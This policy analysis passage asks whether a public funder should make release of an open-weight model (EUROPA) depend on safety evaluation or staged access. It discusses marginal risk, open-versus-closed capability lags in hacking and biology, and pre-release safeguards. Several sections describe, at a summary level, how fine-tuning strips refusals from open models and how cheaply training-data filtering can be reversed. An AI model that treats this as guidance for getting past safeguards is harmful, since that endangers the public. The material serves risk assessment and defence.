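For models below the threshold, which could well include EUROPA or a specialised biological model, there may be no earlier check for the funder to duplicate. Above the threshold, a funder could avoid most of the duplication by relying on the evaluation that the provider must already carry out. The remaining danger, that the funder will make arbitrary decisions, depends on how it writes its terms. Anthropic, while protesting against the June order, accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is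 "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

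## The case for making release depend on evaluation or staged access

Supporters of a release condition argue that nobody can know whether EUROPA or any other funded model will be dangerous when the funder signs the contract, and that a duty to publish leaves the developer with no good way to act on what it learns later. Some supporters would publish every model unless tests reveal a serious danger, while others would keep the weights of the most capable models closed.

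### From two options to a scale

The idea is older than OpenEuroLLM. In February 2023, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face set out a scale of release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, from fully closed models, through gradual release and several kinds of hosted access, to downloadable weights and full openness. A developer that found full openness too risky could therefore still offer some access.

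Later that year, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They agreed that open source had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but thought that some highly capable models of the near future might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits. They thought developers shouldn't release such models openly, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers special access.

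Neither work was about grant contracts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, comes a little closer. Its main proposal is that developers should open a model only in proportion to its demonstrated safety. Özcan and colleagues count funders among the "builders and enablers" of AI and want them to pay for better release evaluations and protected research access. They don't propose that funders write a release condition into their grants, but such a condition is a natural way to apply their principle to a publicly funded model.

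### Why the funder should decide before training

The argument starts from the fact that once the weights are out, the developer's means of controlling the model are "lost permanently", as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore strongly emphasizes what developers do before release.

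The irreversibility of open release is a strong reason to require evaluation or staged access only when a mistake could do serious harm and the developer could learn more by waiting. The argument therefore also depends on some uncertainty about what the model will be able to do.

EUROPA shows how much can change between a commitment to open weights and the model's release. The Commission launched the competition in February 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the UK AI Security Institute had seen since it began testing. EUROPA may never come close to that level. But the officials who asked for open weights in February couldn't have taken those results into account, and Domyn doesn't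 plan to release the model until 2027. Özcan and colleagues warn that without tests before release, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it.

The funder also shares responsibility for the release, because its contract requires publication. It has the most influence before training starts, while applicants are still seeking funding. Some precautions, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, are also much harder to take once training has begun.

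This part of the argument is weaker for OpenEuroLLM, whose members might well publish everything without being required to. If the funder deleted its publication duty, probably very little would change. Only a clause that required tests, and restricted release if the results were bad, would make a difference there.

### What an early promise costs

A promise to publish made before the model exists removes the option to stop. A simple example with invented numbers shows why this matters.

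Suppose a funder thinks a planned model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Publishing a harmless model would be worth 100 units of public benefit, and publishing a dangerous one would do 500 units of net harm. Offering the model only as a hosted service would be worth 30 units either way. If the developer publishes without testing, the expected value is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

That is better than hosting, so a funder that could learn nothing more should choose publication.

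Now suppose the developer can run a test that costs 5 units in money and delay. The test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. There is then an 81% chance that the model is harmless and passes, a 15% chance that the test flags it, rightly or wrongly, and a 4% chance that it is dangerous and passes anyway. If the developer publishes after a pass and hosts the model after a failure, the expected value is:

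0.81 × 100 + 0.15 × 30 − 0.04 × 500 − 5 = 60.5

| Contract terms | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Host the model without testing | 30 |
| Publish without testing | 40 |
| Test, but publish whatever the result | 35 |
| Test, and publish only after a pass | 60.5 |

The same imperfect test adds about 20 units under one contract and wastes 5 under the other, because it has value only if somebody can act on the result. Instead of withholding the model, a developer that finds a problem might be able to fix it before publishing, or warn the people who would have to defend against it. But if the fix fails, a developer required to publish has to release a model it knows is dangerous.

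With the figures in this example, testing is worthwhile only if the chance that a model is dangerous is above about 3.7%. If the chance were only 1%, a flagged model would still be harmless about 94% of the time, and publishing it would have a higher expected value than hosting it. The result wouldn't change a sensible decision, so the test would waste money. The argument supports a condition for unusually capable models, or for specialised ones in areas such as biology, but not for every grant that produces a model. It also depends on the test catching a fair share of dangerous models, which is far from certain once people can modify the weights.

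The arithmetic in the example leaves out what is probably the best reason for an unconditional duty to release. Funders ask for early promises partly because a company might otherwise use the public computing time to build something valuable and then cite safety as an excuse to keep it private. A loosely worded condition would allow this. To keep both the promise and the option to stop a release, the funder would need someone other than the developer to judge the test results, which would make the condition slower and more expensive to apply.

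### Publish unless a test finds danger

In the mildest version, the developer tests the finished model and publishes the weights unless the tests reveal a serious danger.

The most useful tests for this purpose give auditors the model's weights, so they can fine-tune it as an attacker would and measure the worst it can do, instead of only asking it questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates these full-access audits and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques, though it describes the ratings as its researchers' best guesses. It presents the audits as a way to inform release decisions but doesn't say what result should stop a release.

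Supporters of release conditions disagree most about what to do when a test is inconclusive. If publication is the default, the developer releases the weights. Özcan and colleagues would withhold them, because they want developers to open a model only if credible evidence shows that the developers can manage its risks. Evaluations of advanced models often leave a lot of doubt, so the choice of default could easily affect more releases than the exact danger threshold.

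*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) combines several approaches by sorting models into three zones. The team includes staff from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes very capable open models. A developer can publish a green model in full, but a model is green only if its risk stays acceptable even after somebody has removed the safeguards. A yellow model gets restricted or staged access. For a red model, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

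They set a lower threshold for unacceptable danger in an open model than in a hosted one, because every kind of user gets the weights at once, including the few who can modify them and pass the result on to everyone else. They also call for the most intensive tests and an outside audit for models more capable than the best closed ones, but only simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier. The available evidence about its computing power suggests that EUROPA could well belong in the second group, in which case such a condition might delay it very little.

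### Widen access in steps

One expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested a staged release, starting with research papers and the general design, then a hosted version, and finally the weights once the developer better understands the model's safety. Thinking Machines develops open models itself, but its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes release as irreversible and supports staged releases alongside safety testing.

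Staged access can be useful even if the developer is certain to publish the model eventually. People who protect hospitals or power grids could use a hosted model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get an unrestricted copy. The UK AI Security Institute similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

Staged access is less reliable as a test. During the hosted stage, the developer's filters and account bans are working, and most criminals would rather not use a service that keeps logs. Six months without incident would give some evidence about accidents among ordinary users, but much less about what will happen once those controls are gone. The contract would also have to specify what happens if a stage goes badly. Otherwise the developer would still have to release the model openly, only later.

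### Keep the most capable weights closed

Under the strictest version, the developer doesn't publish the weights of any model above a set capability level. Özcan and colleagues write that a model that can't be released safely "must not be released at all". The UK AI Security Institute lists the same option as a strong defence against many of the risks, but as one of several tools.

Most supporters would still give people some way to use such a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes one option, a hosted service for identified users. For research, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting approved scientists download the model, much as UK Biobank gives vetted researchers access to volunteers' health data. They also suggest sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without holding its weights. A sandbox is safer because each approved download creates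 another copy that somebody could leak.

Hosting also costs money for as long as the service runs, whereas publishing the weights costs almost nothing after release. A three-year grant can't pay for hosting in the fifth year, so a funder that wanted to offer hosted access instead of weights would have to budget for it separately. Otherwise, users would eventually lose access to the model.

The Centre for Future Generations applied its approach to EU policy in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, which mentions OpenEuroLLM among Europe's efforts. The think tank wants tiered release standards and opposes requiring public bodies to use open-source AI where it is materially worse than the closed alternative. But it also suggests that applicants with open-source plans could get preferential treatment when the EU allots computing time. This would reward teams for promising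 openness before anyone could show that their models were safe, unless a promise to publish after a successful evaluation earned the same preference. Under that condition, the preference would be compatible with tiered release standards.

### Temporary restrictions that last

Critics worry that a temporary restriction will become permanent. Officials rarely get blamed for withholding a model, and they can always ask for another test. Supporters partly concede the point. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually become too capable for any form of openness to be safe, leaving most of the world without access, and they accept that this may be the safest course.

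In at least one recent case, a developer released a model's weights after first restricting access. Z.AI cited dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities could serve both defenders and attackers, when it restricted GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and wider hosted access followed. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and release preparations. This shows that a restriction can end, but Z.AI set and lifted this one alone, and its business depends on publishing models. A public official with no product to sell would have less reason to lift a restriction quickly.

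The reason for holding a model back should also weaken over time, because withholding it protects fewer people if other developers publish equally capable models. But by then the model will be out of date, and releasing it only when nobody wants it is not much better than refusing to release it.

*Position* (2025) suggests one way to limit the damage. It proposes that large AI companies release small "analog" versions of their leading models, with weights, documentation and a permissive licence, within one to three months of deploying the large model. A funder could adapt this by requiring a smaller model by a fixed date, whether or not the large one is released. Researchers could then study the smaller model, and small companies could adapt it. A ministry that needed the full model on its own servers still wouldn't have it. It might also reasonably distrust a hosted substitute after the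 events of June 2026, when, as Baker adds, OpenAI was also persuaded to withhold its latest release.

### Who gains from a condition

Companies that sell access to closed models have an interest in rules against open ones. In October 2026, Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's international chief, told Bloomberg TV that open models carry more risk "by definition", according to Constantin (2026). Constantin noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has stated a narrower position. Princen's claim is plausible if it compares open and closed releases of the same dangerous model. It doesn't follow that a modest open model is riskier than a much more capable closed one, which is the kind of model EUROPA would probably have to compete with.

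The support of Thinking Machines and Z.AI makes it harder to dismiss release conditions as a plan by closed developers to get rid of competitors. The burden could still be uneven. Testing has fixed costs that a large company would hardly notice but a university might struggle to pay. A condition in EU grants would also bind European teams but not Alibaba or Meta. A funder can cover the tests in the grant and limit them to the most capable models, but it can't remove the disadvantage of launching later, which is another reason to keep the evaluation short.

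### Scale and danger

A model can be classified as posing systemic risk because of its training compute, before anyone has found it dangerous. Critics are right that training compute alone would be a poor reason to withhold a model. Domyn's older Colosseum-355B probably exceeded the compute threshold even though it performed well below frontier models. Özcan and colleagues also treat size as only a proxy for risk, and note that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others.

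This objection defeats a clause that bans publication of any model with systemic-risk status. It is much weaker against a clause that uses the status to decide which models to test, because a large but unremarkable model could pass the tests and be released. A funder could also go beyond the AI Act's categories and require the same evaluation for a small protein-design model like ESM3, which falls far below the compute threshold but could raise more serious concerns about misuse than a much larger chatbot.

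## How much risk one more open model adds

People who want to misuse an AI model can already download very capable ones, mostly from Chinese companies. EUROPA would add to the danger only if its weights let somebody do harm that existing models and tools don't make possible. Researchers call this extra danger marginal risk, and the two sides of the release debate disagree about how large it would be.

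### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess marginal risk in six steps, which they adapted from computer security. Applied to EUROPA, with hacking as the example, the steps look like this:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names one kind of misuse, who might attempt it and what resources they have. "Hackers might use EUROPA" is too vague to assess. "A small criminal group might use EUROPA to break into poorly defended company networks" is specific enough.
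2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals broke into networks long before language models existed, and they can now also download models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies use several layers of protection, search their own software for flaws and pay outsiders who report them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst compares the harm the group could do with EUROPA's weights and without them. If EUROPA only repeats what GLM-5.3 can do, the difference is close to zero.
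5. Judge how easily people could defend against anything new. Defenders could use EUROPA too, for example to find and repair flaws before criminals do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For EUROPA, the biggest uncertainty is which other open models will exist when it comes out in 2027.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six studies didn't show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

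The framework sometimes weighs against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, because people with little skill can use them to make sexual images of a particular person without consent, and good defences are hard to find. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used other automated tools for years and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this. But that judgement was about the models of early 2024, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The test results from 2026 give reason to doubt both assumptions.

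How much risk publishing EUROPA adds can depend on the alternative it is compared with. Under a release condition, the usual alternative is to host the model, so a funder should compare a published EUROPA with a hosted one, with the other open models existing in both cases. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe. Its filters can fail, and the company running it may struggle to tell a criminal looking for software flaws from a security engineer doing the same work.

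The framework also doesn't weigh the risks of a release against the benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and a funder needs to consider both.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much risk EUROPA could add depends mostly on how good the other open models are. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, and it released the weights in November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the model scored above models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta, and above OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra, on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists its score as 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

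On these general tests, the best open model is roughly level with closed models that were among the strongest that autumn. Government evaluators find a clearer gap, especially in hacking. The two most active, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), usually express the gap in months, by finding the older closed model that an open one now matches.

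The UK institute published its first such comparison in July 2026. It used 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 normally need more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

The institute also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Completing the attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Based on both tests, the institute estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

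CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's hacking ability at the same level and its overall ability at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that an earlier CAISI test had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, used a separate index and found a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

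The most recent result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger security, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June.

| Evaluator and subject | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Leading US models | About 8 months |
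| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

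A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because closed models improved quickly in the spring. In July, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In the test "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser component into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never achieved it.

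More capable models have also come out since Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the UK institute's hardest simulated network. The network represents a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed it.

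### What people can already do with open models

Simulated networks make attacks look easier than they would be on real ones. One such network, "The Last Ones", has no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path through it. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, which CAISI takes as a sign that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks once somebody has given it access.

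An experiment on real software suggests that the risk is already substantial. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and compromised six recent versions of the browser. The computing for an attack cost about $1,000.

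GLM-5.3 did less well in tests by the security firm Irregular, completing 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's ability to build attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview and concludes that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what criminals could do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the Firefox experiment gives it some support.

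Price is not much of an obstacle either. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. EUROPA could hardly make such attempts much cheaper.

None of this measures actual harm. A model that can break into a test network may add little to what an experienced criminal group already does. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they didn't regard this as evidence of safety because the models were improving so quickly.

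The evidence on biology is much thinner. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models did. But CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer could hold back somebody trying to make a weapon.

General science tests don't settle the question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Open models may therefore be closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking. But the test can't distinguish leading models well when they all score above 90%, and it doesn't cover practical laboratory work.

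Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which access to a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main barrier. Both studies tested models that are now more than two years old. Özcan and colleagues, drawing on the government-backed International AI Safety Report of January 2025, describe a broad consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated people with average expertise. It is unclear whether today's open models already give that much help, so nobody can calculate EUROPA's marginal biological risk with much confidence.

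### If EUROPA trails other open models

EUROPA will compete with the open models of 2027. If they continue to trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, an open model could match the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra between April and July. EUROPA would have to surpass that model at hacking to give criminals a new ability, and it would probably have to do so with far less computing power than the leading companies use.

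If EUROPA doesn't add to what criminals can already do with open models, a release condition would prevent very little. Criminals who couldn't download EUROPA would download Kimi, which they would probably choose anyway. Gomes argues more broadly that restrictions in a single jurisdiction are unlikely to contain the spread of open models. The condition would also delay access for the hospitals and small companies that wanted EUROPA.

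A model can add some risk without being the most capable. EUROPA is planned to have 500 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about six times as many, so its weights take up about six times as much memory at the same precision. If EUROPA were as good at hacking as Kimi, more people could afford to run it privately. But EUROPA would first have to match a much larger model, and a well-funded group can already rent the hardware to run Kimi.

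### If EUROPA succeeds

If EUROPA beat the best existing systems, as the European Commission intends, and also beat them at hacking, and Domyn published it immediately, the delay of several months between closed and open models would disappear. Defenders would lose that preparation time, which can be valuable. During the limited release of Mythos Preview, selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

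The added harm would not necessarily last. As a rough approximation:

marginal harm ≈ extra harm per month × months until an equally capable open model appears

Holding back EUROPA would prevent about five months of extra harm if another developer published an equal model five months later, and much more if the other developers stopped publishing their best models. So far, they have delayed publication only briefly. For example, when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August, it planned to wait only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

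EUROPA could also pose a marginal risk without being the best model in the world. Developers of closed models keep some control over misuse, so the important comparison is with the best open model. If EUROPA were clearly better at hacking than Kimi but worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, publishing it would still add to the risk.

The Commission therefore can't easily promise taxpayers that EUROPA will beat the state of the art while reassuring critics that it adds nothing to what people can already download. If officials are confident that it adds nothing, they have to justify using so much public computing time by pointing to the model's languages, its European origin or its openness about how it was made.

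They could reply that EUROPA will excel only at harmless tasks. This is plausible for translation or factory planning, but less so for coding, because hacking uses many of the same skills. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Yet the UK institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's new networks. The cuts may have limited the model's hacking skills, but they didn't make it weak. A funder would need to see hacking tests on EUROPA itself before accepting that reply.

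### Small increments

Critics of the marginal-risk approach worry that it excuses every developer from responsibility. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the chance of a successful serious attack by one percentage point. Every developer can truthfully say that its model added almost no risk compared with the previous one, but the ten models together have raised the chance by ten points.

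Something similar happened in 2026. GLM-5.2, from June, reached step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 a month later. On the test with 41 browser flaws, the score rose from 24% to 32%. By November, anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while the hacking ability available to everybody had increased, an increase that a funder looking only at the gap would have missed.

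But the argument applies mainly to developers that set new records. If EUROPA is worse at hacking than Kimi, neither it nor ten models like it would raise the level of hacking ability available to criminals. The models that have raised that level so far came from Moonshot and Z.ai, and conditions in a European grant don't bind either company.

A funder could deal with accumulation by fixing the baseline in advance, for example as the open models that existed when the contract was signed. Small steps by other companies would no longer count in EUROPA's favour. However, the funder might then withhold EUROPA because of abilities that everyone could already get from Kimi, which would protect nobody. This difficulty arises because, as Özcan and colleagues note, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Accumulation is therefore a good reason for common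 rules for every leading developer, but a much weaker reason for one funder to act alone.

A funder that counts only the risk EUROPA adds should also count only the benefit it adds, which is smaller for a company that could adapt Kimi instead.

### Data and methods

Another developer could also learn from a fully open release how to build a better model, so comparing the abilities of the finished models may understate the risk the release adds.

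Publishing a model's training method could also add risk. In July, Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at hacking. A few months after that first version, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the UK institute's new networks. According to Moonshot AI, K3.1 Pro is the same model with much more training after the initial run, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If a European project published an equally effective training method along with its code, developers elsewhere could apply it to models that are already public, including ones far larger than EUROPA.

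How much risk one more open model adds depends on whether its method is new. Prelude's design and much of its data were already public, so dangerous groups probably learned almost nothing from its release. A small criminal group also couldn't afford a large training run. Companies and governments would be best placed to use a new method, and many of them have capable researchers of their own.

Published training data also help with safety, because researchers can check whether a model learned from dangerous material and whether it did well on a test only because it had seen the answers in training. Kapoor and colleagues note that weights alone don't allow these checks. A funder worried about one unusually powerful training method could delay publishing that method and still release the rest.

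### Smaller languages

Existing models work much less well in some of EUROPA's 24 languages than in English. EUROPA could improve on them in those languages even if it trails Kimi in everything else. An Estonian school or a Maltese court might get its first really good open model.

A model that writes fluently in a small language might also help fraudsters. Kapoor and colleagues list scam emails and disinformation among the possible misuses, and both depend on fluent writing. Clumsy grammar still gives away some foreign scammers in small languages. Spam filters may also be weaker in these languages because their developers have had fewer examples to learn from. Even a model that is poor at hacking could therefore pose some marginal risk.

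This worry is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The official evaluations of GLM-5.2 and the Kimi models didn't test how convincing the models' scam messages were in Estonian or Maltese. Criminals can already use translation tools, hosted chatbots, and freely available multilingual models such as Prelude and Apertus. Another open model might improve on these only slightly, or the improvement might matter a lot in a language with half a million speakers.

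The same fluency could help defenders, for example by letting a bank train a better filter for Maltese scam messages. Slightly better scam emails also do limited and familiar harm, unlike a severe biological or cyber attack. That harm could justify warning banks and police before a release, or paying for better filters, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the weights from every Estonian school.

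## Whether tests and safeguards before release hold once weights are public

Somebody has to test EUROPA before publication to find out what it would add to existing open models, while the result can still change the decision to publish. After publication anybody can retrain the model, so a version that does harm may behave very differently from the one tested. The test result can also go out of date while the weights stay public.

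### Testing what users could make of a model

Developers usually test a model in the form they plan to release, which can be badly misleading for an open one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give an example from their own company, OpenAI, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. One of OpenAI's tests consists of long questions about the stages of a biological attack, on which experts score about 20%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further and removed the refusals, it scored higher than the experts. A funder that saw only the first score would have learned almost nothing about the risk of publishing the weights.

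Most people who misuse a model don't need to retrain it themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already trained versions of thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals, and according to Özcan and colleagues, standard evaluations often miss the change. A hospital that adapted a model to its clinical notes might therefore weaken the refusals without noticing.

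In a worst-case evaluation, testers try to modify the model as a capable attacker would, then test the result. This reflects the real risk much more closely than testing the released version, but shows only what one team managed with its time and tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such assessments as necessary for open models, but says it is still unclear how to do them rigorously. They are also rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

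### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training system to make one version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests, and others trained to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They didn't release any of these versions.

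They compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" danger level in its internal risk framework. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Tests | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against other open models |
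|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Usually the best, often by very little |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |
| Hacking competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

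The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same extra training. But a determined attacker might have got further than they did, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were fairly simple, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

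METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six urgent requests implemented. In the sixth, it had asked for clear criteria for the High level, but OpenAI said only that it had set internal thresholds in advance. Outsiders can therefore see that the modified gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close o3 was to the High threshold.

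METR's task was also narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. The study considered only some kinds of attacker. METR gives an example that was out of scope, a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes its own weights.

Even so, this is much better evidence than most developers provide. It supports the conclusion that, in August 2025, a well-funded attacker would have gained little from gpt-oss that other models didn't already offer. The AI Act's duty to evaluate a model with systemic risk doesn't specify how much money and skill testers should assume an attacker has, and EUROPA's result could depend heavily on that assumption.

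### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Because attackers can easily remove refusals, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed.

Their filter first searched each document for suspicious terms. One version dropped every document with enough of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, used for the last phase of training, a small language model checked the suspicious documents and put back the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

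O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats and about as well on everything else. They also resisted further training on up to about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards the team had added after training.

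Filtering had clear limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in a document. A further safeguard, added after training, helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests.
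- Adding deliberately false biology texts to the training data didn't improve on filtering alone.

The resistance is also modest in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model. They acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps of retraining could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle may be getting good data. The dataset and tests they used, which cover fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

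Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, was more confident in a University of Oxford press release (2025), saying the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is hard to defend given a later estimate by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026). In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they calculate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data.

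### Newer results

Four follow-up studies from 2026 used models no larger than those O'Brien and colleagues used, but three of them trained language models of several sizes to see whether the protection grows with model size.

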